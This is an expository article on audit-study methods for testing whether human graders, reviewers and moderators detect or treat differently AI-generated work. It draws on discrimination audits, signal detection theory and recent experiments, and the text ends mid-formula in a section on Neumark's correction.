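# Audit studies of whether human overseers can detect AI-generated work

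## What an audit study is and why overseers might be audited

An audit study is a field experiment in which researchers send matched items to people who do not know which items are part of the test, and compare how those people respond. The items may be job applicants, flat-hunters, letters or essays. They are alike in everything that should matter and differ in one feature, so a consistent difference in the responses suggests that feature is the cause. Social scientists developed the method mainly to measure racial discrimination in hiring and housing.

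Universities, journals, public agencies and websites rely on overseers, meaning people who judge, approve or filter what others write, such as graders, peer reviewers, officials and moderators. Some of that writing now comes from AI systems. The same audit design can test whether overseers notice when a text is AI-generated, and whether they treat it differently even when they don't notice. Researchers have run few true audits on this. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people knew they were looking for machine text, which differs from their ordinary work.

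### Testers in pairs

The older form of audit uses live people. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) describes a version for rental housing. Researchers recruit two testers, one Black and one white, give them identical rental histories, and train them to act alike. They send both to the same agent, one after the other in random order, and estimate discrimination from the difference in how the agent treats them. When John Yinger studied the Boston market in 1981, rental agents discussed 17% more units with white testers than with Black ones and invited them to inspect 57% more. A paired test is an audit like this, in which the same person or office receives both members of a matched pair.

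Accounts of the method's origin differ. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, writes that social scientists have used it since the 1950s, while Pager (2007), in *The Use of Field Experiments for Studies of Employment Discrimination*, credits the US Department of Housing and Urban Development with pioneering it in the 1970s. Between those dates, British researchers sent matched actors to apply for jobs and homes in England, and local American fair-housing groups ran their own tests, often to enforce the new housing law of 1968, with data collection a secondary aim.

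Job audits follow the same plan. *Identifying Discrimination at Work* (Pager and Western, 2012) describes a New York study in which researchers hired young men to play job applicants. The researchers matched them on height, weight, attractiveness and manner of speaking, gave them equivalent fictitious résumés, and sent them to 340 employers with entry-level vacancies. White testers got a callback or job offer 31% of the time, Latino testers 25% and Black testers 15%.

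Testers could see hardly any of this bias from a single visit; it was visible only when their reports were compared. At one clothing store, the employer told the Black tester that she had just filled the job and would call people in if the new hire didn't work out. She told the Latino tester much the same, then asked the white tester, who came last, to start the next morning. After each visit, the testers rated how well the employer had treated them on a scale of 1 to 100. Black testers' ratings averaged 69.6 overall and 67.5 when they had fared worse than a partner. Excluding jobs offered on the spot, the ratings had almost no correlation with who later got a call.

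That person also needs many reports. Pager and Western point out that an employer with no racial preference who must choose between two equal candidates will pick the white one half the time, so a single pair proves nothing about a single employer. Research audits estimate how common differential treatment is across a whole market, while a lawyer building a case against one firm has to test that firm repeatedly.

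### The résumé experiment

Live testers are expensive, and no two are identical, however long they train together. They also know what the study is about, so they may behave, knowingly or not, in ways that produce the result they expect. A correspondence test avoids these problems by replacing testers with written material, such as applications, emails or essays. Researchers in Britain were using correspondence tests by 1970. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés.

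The researchers began with real résumés that job seekers had posted online more than six months earlier. They removed the names and contact details, then adapted Boston résumés for Chicago and Chicago résumés for Boston by substituting local schools and employers, so that no fictitious applicant too closely resembled a real job seeker. They sorted the résumés into weaker and stronger pools and added a few extras to the stronger ones, such as a certificate, a foreign language or volunteering.

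The researchers used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to pick first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then checked the names by asking people in public places around Chicago what race each one suggested. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively African-American in the birth records but failed this check because many people did not associate them with that group.

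For each advertisement the researchers usually sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. A random draw gave one of each a name like Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other two got names like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. In all they sent 4,870 résumés to more than 1,300 advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs, and waited for employers to ring the voicemail boxes they had set up. These are the callback rates that Bertrand and Mullainathan recorded:

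| Résumés | White-sounding names | African-American-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Weaker | 8.50% | 6.19% |
| Stronger | 10.79% | 6.70% |

Résumés with white-sounding names, such as Emily, received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha. The rates were one callback for every 10 résumés and one for every 15, respectively. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the gap must be due to the names. A better résumé raised the callback rate by more than two percentage points for white-sounding names, but by only half a point for Black-sounding names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

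The results look less dramatic when counted by advertisement. Employers called nobody for 83% of the advertisements and equal numbers from each group for about another 5%. They called more applicants with white-sounding names for 8.4% and more with African-American-sounding names for 3.5%. The finding therefore rests on the roughly one advertisement in eight where employers treated the two groups differently, and most of the effort in an audit of this kind goes into pairs that provide no information.

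The authors acknowledged several weaknesses. A callback is not a job, a name only suggests race and some employers may not have noticed it, and newspaper advertisements are one of several ways to find work. Critics of the method also question whether matched items are ever truly matched. Still, later and much larger experiments have found similar gaps. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American employers and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, with large differences between companies. The method is now common enough that *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (2026), a meta-analysis, could compare hiring with housing on five grounds of discrimination using only correspondence audits from 2000 to 2024.

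### Why researchers did not simply ask

Surveys are much less trouble to run than audits, but the usual objection to them is social desirability bias, meaning that people asked about discrimination lean towards the answer that makes them look good. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) gives this bias as the main reason for running audits.

Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared what employers said about hiring people with criminal records with what the same employers did. Testers, some of whom listed a drug conviction on their résumés, applied for jobs with 350 Milwaukee employers. Months later, the researchers telephoned those employers and asked how likely they would be to hire an applicant with a drug conviction. According to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*, more than 60% said they were somewhat or very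 likely to, whatever the applicant's race. But they had called back only 17% of the white testers with a conviction and 5% of the Black testers with one.

The drop from 60% to 17% partly reflects how seldom employers respond to any applicant, since even white testers in Milwaukee with no conviction got a positive response only 34% of the time. The racial gap is harder to explain this way, because race made no difference to employers' answers on the telephone but a threefold difference in their hiring.

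The New York employers in Pager and Western who insisted on hiring the best person regardless of colour often seemed to be weighing qualifications, but they weighed them differently for different people. Some may have lied about how they hired, but the owner of a moving company may well have believed that he was applying one rule to all three testers. He turned away the Black and Latino testers for lack of moving experience. He told the white tester, whose background was the same, that his time at a storage company had a little to do with moving, and invited him to an interview.

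Psychologists have long argued that this sort of blindness is ordinary. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which something had demonstrably changed people's judgments or behaviour, and found that people mostly could not report what it was. In one experiment, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, participants wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards the position they had argued. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and reported no change. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgment by consulting a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, not by observing the cause through introspection. The explanation is right when the real cause is both obvious and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

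We can accept the practical point even if we doubt that introspection is quite this poor. If people misreport how they decide, or don't know, asking them is a bad way to find out. A researcher will learn more by varying one thing and watching what they do.

### From employers to overseers

In an audit of overseers, a grader might take the place of the employer, and an essay's origin the place of the name. The origin is whoever or whatever produced the essay, whether a person, an AI system, or both. A grader may be unable to say whether an essay is AI-generated and still mark it up for being fluent or down for being bland. Similarly, a legislator's office might answer fewer AI-generated letters, and a moderator might remove more AI-generated posts, and each would sincerely give quality as the reason. Any such gap in grades, replies, acceptances or removals between AI-generated and human-written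 items is differential treatment. It can happen without the overseer ever suspecting that an item is AI-generated, and on Nisbett and Wilson's account, asking the overseer about it afterwards would be of little use.

Laboratory evidence suggests that academic judgments can be biased in this way. The National Research Council recounts an experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross in which participants watched a video of a girl performing unevenly on an oral test. Participants who had first seen her playing in a poor neighbourhood rated her well below her grade level, while those who had first seen her in a wealthy one rated her at grade level. Both groups saw the same test performance and thought they were judging it.

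In a hiring audit, a good result is no gap, but in an exam that forbids AI, a marker who treats AI-generated answers exactly like students' own has missed what the rules require markers to catch. The researcher therefore wants to count flags, which are overseers' unprompted reports that something is wrong with an item. The hit rate is the share of AI-generated items that overseers identify or flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-written items that they wrongly identify or flag as AI-generated. The two rates need to be read together, because a marker who accused every student would have a perfect hit rate.

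Origin is also harder to vary than a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan could put either kind of name on the same résumé, but nobody can change who wrote an essay without changing its words. A researcher can freely change the label, which is what the overseer is told about a text's origin, whether true or false. Changing labels shows how people feel about AI-generated work, but not whether they would have noticed it without being told. The résumé researchers also knew which names they had used, whereas someone who uses real students' essays as the human half of a comparison cannot be sure the students wrote them. Items that are counted as human-written but were partly or wholly produced by AI are contaminated controls, and they make every comparison that includes them less clear.

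### Audits, blind judging and "auditing AI"

Most research on whether people can recognise machine text uses blind judging experiments. Researchers give participants a set of texts without revealing their origins and ask which ones came from a machine, so participants know they are being tested on detection. Pager makes the same distinction in research on hiring, between studies that ask undergraduates to rate hypothetical applicants and studies that present equally qualified applicants to employers who are really recruiting.

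Blind judging lets the experimenter control what people read, ask them directly, and get an answer for every item. The experimenter can then use those answers to calculate sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart, separately from how ready they are to say "AI". But the National Research Council notes that laboratory experiments, by their nature, cannot establish how often something happens in the world, and that participants may worry about how their behaviour looks and stop reacting spontaneously.

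Experiments could overstate or understate how much machine text overseers detect at work, so finding out requires testing them there. Volunteers looking for machine text probably pay more attention to it than a grader who is on the fortieth script of the evening and thinking about the mark scheme. But the grader may also know how the student usually writes and has professional reasons to care, while a volunteer judging anonymous paragraphs has neither advantage. In research on discrimination, according to the National Research Council, many laboratory results have failed to generalise to the field, while some effects have turned out stronger there.

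An audit study requires some secrecy. In the University of Reading study, for example, researchers got AI-written exam answers past markers who didn't know they were being tested. Researchers can reduce the secrecy by giving overseers advance notice that some items will be tests, without saying which. The study is still an audit, but the overseers are slightly more on guard.

"Auditing AI" usually means examining an AI system or its provider, whereas an audit of overseers uses AI only to write the test items and tests the people who read them. Mökander divides AI auditing into technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system produces from different inputs, and process-oriented audits, which examine how its provider manages quality and risk. Both draw heavily on financial and safety auditing, where an independent examiner checks an organisation against a standard. Some AI audits also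 borrow from the social-science tradition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for example, tested systems that classify faces by gender and found them significantly more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women.

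## What such a study can measure

Suppose a university secretly adds ten AI-generated essays to a marker's pile. It can count how many she flags without prompting. It can compare her marks for those essays with her marks for similar human-written ones, which measures differential treatment. It can also return the essays and ask her which ones a machine wrote, which measures identification. The claim that "markers failed to spot AI essays" could be based on any of these results, and they may differ. She might suspect four essays while marking, report one, and grade all ten as she would have graded human-written work. When asked directly, she might name six, because she would then look for signs she had no reason to look for earlier.

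### What marks and flags can't prove

Equal marks for AI and human essays don't prove that the marker failed to notice the AI work. She may have noticed and not cared, thought the rules allowed it, or decided that a suspicion she couldn't prove wasn't worth the paperwork. Average marks can also be equal when suspicion did affect the marking, for example if the AI essays are good enough to earn three extra marks and a suspicious marker takes three off.

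Unequal marks don't prove detection either, because the texts may differ in quality. A reader can mark a passage down for its clichés without wondering who wrote it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing liked prompted AI passages less the more strongly a software detector classed them as AI-generated. Stylistic features, particularly clichés, accounted for about 16% of that link.

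Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) compared pairs of texts, one human-written and one AI-generated. They found the human text easier to read only about 30% of the time, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. A marker with the same habits would give the AI essay more credit for clarity and be more confident that a student wrote it.

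An overseer who flags an item without being asked suspects that it is AI-generated, but the suspicion may be wrong. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which readers say that a book seems AI-generated. Some of these reviewers may recognise machine prose, while others may only think they do. An audit has an advantage here because the researcher knows where the items came from and can count false alarms as well as correct flags.

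### Sensitivity and the criterion

Sensitivity, or d′, comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception. Applied to marking, the theory assumes that every essay arouses some degree of suspicion. AI-generated essays arouse more on average than students' essays, but their ranges overlap because some essays of each kind read like the other. The marker says "AI" whenever her suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. If she lowers it, she catches more AI essays but also wrongly accuses more students.

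Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the marker's average suspicion of AI essays and her average suspicion of human essays. The other measure, c, is how far her threshold for saying "AI" is from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means she is reluctant to say "AI". Some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses its meaning.

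If a marker flags 30% of AI-generated essays and 10% of human-written ones, d′ is −0.52 + 1.28, or about 0.76. If the marker flags 30% of both, the hit rate is the same but d′ is zero, because a flag no longer helps distinguish AI-generated essays from human-written ones. The table adds a third case, a marker who is far more willing to say "AI", and gives the share of correct answers when half the essays are AI-generated.

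| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0 | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 | 50% |

The markers in the top two rows are about equally good at telling the essays apart, although one has more correct answers. The choice between them would matter to a university, because the marker with a 65% hit rate also wrongly accuses more than a third of the honest students.

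The distinction between overseers' ability to detect AI-generated work and their willingness to flag it matters in practice because fatigue and training can change either one. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because their criterion changes. They can still tell good items from bad but are less willing to reject an item. A marker who flags less work late in the evening may likewise be noticing as much as before.

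*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that analysts' sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36 after training, while their response bias (c) moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12 towards saying "AI". The study needed to check for bias because the training session showed 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might simply have taught analysts to say "AI" more often.

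In audits, unprompted flags may be so rare that many overseers never flag a human-written item. The formula then gives no finite score, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction to measure how well people identified AI teammates, and excluded "not sure" answers.

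With this correction, d′ depends on the number of items. If a marker flags 3 of 10 AI essays and no human ones, her d′ is 1.78 with 40 human essays and 2.55 with 400. Some of that increase is justified, since 400 essays without a false alarm are stronger evidence than 40, but it makes audits of different sizes hard to compare. Pooling the overseers' answers removes most zeros, but this only makes sense if the overseers are similarly sensitive and cautious.

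The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for human and AI essays. Researchers can test this with ratings, such as a six-point scale from "certainly human" to "certainly AI", but not with yes-or-no answers. When a study compares flags with answers to a direct question, unequal spreads alone may make the two d′ values differ, because reporting a student takes much more suspicion than ticking a box. A low d′ from flags would then not show that the overseers had missed anything.

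### Crossing origin with label

Comparing how overseers respond to AI-generated and human-written items mixes the effect of the text with the effect of who overseers believe wrote it. Researchers can separate the two by varying the label independently of the origin, so that both kinds of text appear under both the "AI" and "human" labels.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with advice to a friend facing a break-up. They took 100 pieces of advice, half by people and half by GPT-4, and had each participant rate five of them. They told some participants that people had written the advice, told others that AI had, and gave a third group no information. These are the average ratings for overall quality, on a five-point scale, from the two groups that received a label:

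| True origin | Told "human" | Told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| AI-generated | 4.13 | 3.91 |

Comparing scores down a column shows the effect of origin with the label held fixed. The AI advice scored 0.49 higher when participants thought all the advice was human, and 0.39 higher when they thought it was all AI. Comparing scores across a row shows the effect of the label with the words held fixed. Labeling the advice AI-generated lowered the scores of the human texts by 0.12 and the AI texts by 0.22. The 0.10 difference between those two drops is the interaction, which measures how much more the label matters for one kind of text than for the other. Only the effect of origin was statistically significant.

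An origin effect of this kind reflects every difference between the two sets of texts, including quality, length and tone. It also depends on which texts the researchers choose. Festor and colleagues used the 50 AI texts and 50 human texts that earlier readers had judged most human, so their result applies to AI advice that passes as human fairly well.

The study dropped 288 of its 931 participants for misremembering what the instructions had said about authorship. This left 218 people in the "human" group, 268 in the "AI" group and 155 in the group with no label. If the groups began with about 310 people each, the group with no label lost about half its members, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike.

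Many studies run only part of this design. As *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out, an experiment in which people made every item can estimate a label effect but not an origin effect. An ordinary audit can't estimate a label effect, because it presents both human and AI-generated text under a single label. That label is usually an implied "human", since a candidate's number on an exam script implies that the candidate wrote it. The audit therefore fills only the "human" column of the table. It can measure how differently overseers treat AI-generated work, but not how much of the difference comes from suspicion.

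Testing how an AI label affects the reading of human writing would mean telling a legislator's office that a constituent's own letter came from a chatbot. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) avoids such false labels. Participants edited human-written and AI-generated scientific abstracts, and the researchers told some of the editors the true source. Comparing informed and uninformed editors of the same abstracts measures the effect of honest disclosure. But nobody sees a human abstract labeled as AI-generated, so the design can't completely separate the effect of the label from the effect of the actual source.

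Even a full set of false labels doesn't control what people believe about who wrote a text. Some participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) suspected AI behind comments presented as human because the writing seemed too polished. Others saw typos or emotional language in comments presented as AI and inferred a human author. Studies can also record these beliefs. *A moral Turing test* asked participants to guess who wrote each answer to a moral question, then analysed their agreement with the answers by both actual and perceived author. The comparison by perceived author is harder to interpret because nobody assigned those beliefs at random. Participants may decide that a person wrote an answer because they agree with it.

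### Asking overseers what they knew

Overseers may treat AI-generated work differently from human work without recognizing that it is AI-generated. A researcher has to ask them whether they recognized it, and asking before they have decided can change the decision.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, measured how large this change can be. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application. ChatGPT had generated every email. After reading it, one group learned that Alex had written it alone, another that AI had written it all, and a third that either was possible. A fourth group heard nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence. On a standardised scale the average ratings were:

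| What participants heard | Rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

People who were told nothing rated Alex as they would have if they had known he wrote the email himself. Raising the possibility that he had used AI lowered the rating by about half a standard deviation. The emails were hypothetical and no one's job depended on them, but an audit questionnaire that mentions AI before overseers have submitted their marks would create some of the suspicion it is meant to measure.

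Zhu and Molnar also used these ratings to estimate suspicion indirectly. If people who are unsure average the ratings from the two certain cases, weighted by how likely they think each case is, then the "could be either" group put the chance of AI at (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or just over 19%. The same calculation gives about zero for the group that was told nothing.

In an audit, the overseer makes her decision first and then answers questions that move from the general to the specific. The researcher can ask her to explain the decision in her own words, then whether anything about the item seemed odd, and only then whether she thought AI had written it. An identification test with confidence ratings can come last. The early answers deserve more weight because once the overseer learns that the study is about AI, she may sincerely recall a suspicion she never had, much as Nisbett and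 Wilson's participants gave plausible reasons that were not the real ones.

Suppose that AI-generated essays received lower marks, and that some markers said afterwards they had thought a student wrote them. If those markers also gave the essays lower marks, analysing them separately would not be a sound way to show that they did so unconsciously. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) explains the problem with this kind of analysis.

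Some markers misreport what they thought, so a group selected by its answers includes people who answered wrongly. Suppose 100 markers each grade one AI-generated essay. Forty notice that AI wrote it and take off ten marks, while sixty don't notice and take off none. When asked later whether they had thought the author was a human or an AI, one in five of each group answers wrongly, through haste, forgetfulness or embarrassment. The markers who answer "human" are 48 who didn't notice and 8 who noticed and took off marks. On average they took off 1.4 marks, which looks like unconscious bias even though none of the 100 markers has any.

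The same thing happens with graded scores, where statisticians call it regression to the mean. Some people who score very low on a test had bad luck that day, so the group tends to do better next time. Shanks checked this with data on 40 people who had searched for a target among patterns, some of which repeated. Fourteen of them seemed unaware of the repetition because they scored no better than chance on the first half of an awareness test. On the second half, their average rose by eight percentage points, so the group as a whole had some awareness of the repetition.

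Shanks's remedy is to measure awareness twice, using one measure to select the unaware people and the other to check that they are unaware. An audit could do this by asking about odd-numbered and even-numbered items separately. Shanks thinks avoiding this kind of selection altogether is even better.

When markers do badly on the identification test, a clear gap in their marks does not prove that the marks contain knowledge their answers lack. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, using the weights of newborn babies. Boys weigh slightly more than girls, but someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55% of the time (a d′ of 0.25). The average weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys still differ unmistakably, because averaging thousands of babies removes the noise without adding information about any one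 baby.

Meyen and colleagues describe a study of lie detection that made this mistake. Participants could not pick out liars when asked, scoring 49.6%, but their reaction times differed on average after they had seen a liar's face. The study concluded that people detect lies better unconsciously. When other researchers used the reaction times to classify each suspect, they were right 50.6% of the time, hardly better than the participants' direct answers. The equivalent check for an audit is to guess each essay's origin from its mark alone and see whether those guesses are right more often than the marker's own.

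### An experiment with warned writers

In one recent experiment, people seemed to respond to cues that nobody can measure. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to each write two short opinion pieces on remote work, one for and one against, with an AI chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, and the other nine did not. They produced 41 usable texts.

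Tabach then recruited judges, mostly through Reddit advertisements. In each comparison, a judge saw a warned writer's text beside an unwarned writer's text on the same side of the argument and chose which one "was written by a human". The judges didn't know that both writers had been given access to the chatbot. Across 1,999 comparisons, the 251 judges chose the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time. If every comparison were independent, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about once in 4,000 tries. The result was nearly identical for texts supporting remote work and texts opposing it.

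The two sets of texts were similar on the features Tabach measured. The median score for how much of a text matched the chatbot's output, where 1 means a straight copy, was 0.953 for warned writers and 0.978 for unwarned ones. Vocabulary, sentence length and the use of "I" and contractions also overlapped heavily. He concludes that the judges were noticing something these features don't capture.

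The effect is small. A forced choice between two texts involves no response criterion, so the share of choices converts directly into sensitivity. A share of 54.13% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.15.

The result also depends a good deal on one person. P26, a warned writer, never messaged the chatbot and wrote both pieces unaided. Judges correctly picked those two texts as human 76% and 72% of the time. Without P26, the warned writers' share falls to 52.11% of the remaining 1,821 comparisons. Tabach notes that this weakens the effect without eliminating it, but the same statistical test now gives a probability of about 7 in 100 that chance alone would produce such a split.

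Even that figure is too generous, because the comparisons aren't independent. They reuse the same 41 texts, which judges chose anywhere from 30% to 76% of the time. Adding judges would measure these texts more precisely but would reveal little about other writers. With 9 people in one group and 12 in the other, a few naturally chatty writers could produce the whole gap. The assignment wasn't random either, since only even-numbered participants got the warning. Tabach acknowledges the clustering and plans an analysis that allows for it.

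The finding that no text feature differed has the same weakness. Tabach compared the features by eye because 21 writers were too few for a statistical test, so the comparison could easily have missed real differences. The medians also don't reflect the writers who mattered most. Six of the 41 texts contained little or no chatbot output, and such texts were more common among the warned writers, so the judges may have succeeded partly by recognizing human writing.

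The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about unconscious cues. The judges knew they were looking for human writing and gave a deliberate answer, so this was blind judging and not an audit. Readers can consciously notice cues that are missing from a researcher's list of features, such as an odd anecdote or a joke. The most confident judges were somewhat more likely to choose the warned writer, which suggests that they had some idea of what they were responding to. The survey never asked judges for their reasons, but they could have consciously noticed the frequent contractions and personal phrasing in P26's essays.

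## Making human and AI versions that can be compared

Unlike two copies of a résumé under different names, a human essay and an AI essay differ in their words, and usually in their arguments, examples and lengths as well. The researcher has to decide which of these to hold fixed, and that decision determines what the study measures.

| How the researcher makes the two versions | Question the comparison answers |
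|---|---|
| A person and an AI system do the same task independently | What happens to someone who hands in AI work instead of their own? |
| Both write up the same content | Do overseers respond to AI wording, apart from the ideas? |
| An AI system gives human drafts increasing amounts of help | How much AI help does it take to change the response? |
| Independent raters score the texts, and the researcher pairs human and AI texts with similar scores | Do overseers treat AI work differently from equally good human work? |

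### Four ways to build the items

Having students and the AI write their essays independently is the simplest approach and the closest to real cheating. If the AI essays score five marks higher, the university learns that cheating raises marks, but not whether the marker preferred the argument, the prose or the absence of spelling mistakes. The researcher should not improve the AI essays, by picking the best of several attempts or cutting dull parts, unless students do the same.

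In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detection software on human and AI passages with the same content. They took 1,992 human-written passages, including news articles, product reviews, novel extracts and résumés, and told four AI models to reproduce the substance and structure of each one without copying its language. The versions were similar in length, with GPT-4.1's Amazon reviews averaging 77 words and the originals 80. But a standard readability formula put the originals at a seventh-grade reading level and the AI versions at a thirteenth-grade level, roughly the first year of university. The AI versions also repeated fewer words. A marker who saw such pairs would be responding to the difficulty of the text as well as to its being AI-generated, and the two are difficult to separate when harder vocabulary is part of how the model writes.

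Human and AI versions can also differ in formatting. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had AI models reduce 4,000 scientific abstracts to their key points and then expand those points into new abstracts. The originals came from a database that used straight quotation marks and two hyphens for a dash, while the AI versions had curved quotation marks and proper dashes. Before training their own detectors, the researchers converted every text to the database's style, which changed 46% of the AI versions and 17% of the originals. An audit needs the same step, because markers may otherwise tell the versions apart by their punctuation.

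The ideas and the wording can also come from different sources. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) had people write 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated stories. Pangram, a commercial detector that analyzes wording, flagged 8% of them as AI-generated, while the researchers' own program, which analyzes ideas, flagged 68%. Markers may likewise notice AI wording and miss AI ideas, or the reverse. A researcher could test this by giving them all four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI wording.

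Many people use AI on their own drafts, so an audit can include texts with different degrees of AI help. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, built a set of about 15,000 samples by having AI polish human texts to different degrees. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, made three AI versions of each of 642 published abstracts. For abstracts from 2013 to 2015, the detector Pangram flagged 64% of the versions in which the model polished the abstract alone, 80% when the model also had the full article, and 97% when the model wrote a new abstract from the article. Even the lightest of these versions went beyond proofreading, because the model was told to make the prose better and more human-sounding. An audit could similarly plot overseers' responses against the degree of AI help.

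With graded versions, researchers also don't have to decide how much AI involvement makes a text AI-generated. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) points out that researchers have no consistent definition of AI-generated text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) counts any human text that an AI has edited as AI prose, even in a collection whose lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, though few universities would call such light editing cheating.

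Matching human and AI versions on quality changes what the result means. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy that banned AI-written essays. The study analysed the programme's real decisions rather than conducting an audit, and used detection software to judge which essays were AI-written. Among applicants with similar grades, experience and references, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission 1.5 percentage points lower. When essay quality was also held constant, the penalty rose to 2.6 points, because the AI-written essays were better on average, which had offset part of the penalty in the first comparison.

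The 1.5-point figure is more useful to an applicant deciding whether to use AI, because it includes the benefit of better prose. The 2.6-point figure is closer to the officers' dislike of AI itself, but it is less trustworthy because AI improves essays. Matching on quality therefore tends to pair a weaker writer who used AI with a stronger one who didn't, and officers may see that difference elsewhere in the file. Statisticians call the resulting error post-treatment bias. The same problem can arise within the text in an audit of anonymous essays, because fluent prose can make up for a thin argument.

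The quality scores must also not be affected by raters' suspicions that a text is AI-written. Isley and colleagues built their quality scale from admissions officers' ratings but dropped the 22 in which an officer thought the essay was very likely AI-written, because those ratings were unusually harsh.

### When equal averages mislead

Even if matching makes human and AI essays equally good on average, and the marker treats them alike, their pass rates can be very different. For example, marks for both kinds of essay might follow a bell curve with an average of 60, but with a standard deviation of 10 marks for the human essays and 5 for the AI essays.

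| Pass mark | Human essays that pass | AI essays that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 98% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 16% | 2% |

If marks for AI essays stay closer to 60 than marks for human essays do, fewer AI essays will reach 70 and fewer will fall below 50. A researcher who compared only pass rates would then conclude that the marker was prejudiced against AI if the pass mark were 70, and in favour of it if the pass mark were 50. A narrower spread for AI is quite plausible, and the grades of the AI answers in the University of Reading study did cluster together.

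The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman described this problem in 1993, in a critique of hiring audits. Neumark (2012) explains the reasoning in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. An employer interviews applicants who seem likely to exceed some standard. The résumé shows some of an applicant's abilities, which the researcher has made equal for Black and white applicants, and the employer has to guess the rest. Suppose she believes, correctly, that the unseen abilities are the same on average in both groups but vary more among white applicants.

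Suppose white and Black applicants have the same unseen abilities on average, but those of white applicants vary more. If the résumés in an audit are weak, only applicants with exceptional unseen abilities will meet an employer's standard, so she will call more white applicants even if she has no dislike of Black ones. If the résumés are strong, only applicants with exceptionally poor unseen abilities will fall short, so she will call more Black applicants. The researcher usually doesn't know whether his résumés are weak or strong compared with those of real applicants, so he can't tell which way the result is biased.

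A marker reads the whole essay and has less to guess, so the variation that matters is in the quality of the essays themselves, but the same arithmetic applies. If AI-generated work matches human work on average but varies less in quality, a journal that rejects most submissions could appear biased against AI-generated papers, and a forum whose moderators remove only the worst posts could appear to favour AI-generated ones, even if both judged every text on its merits.

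If overseers give marks, the researcher can avoid most of this problem by recording the marks as well as the passes. In the example, both sets of marks average 60, so comparing the averages would correctly show no bias. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes, such as quoted prices. But editors, moderators and officials mostly just accept or refuse work.

### Neumark's correction

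For yes-or-no decisions, Neumark's solution is to vary quality on purpose within each group. Applied to essays, his model gives these pass rates:

P(human essay passes) = Φ[(q − t) / σ_H]

P(AI essay passes) = Φ[(q + b − t) / σ_A]

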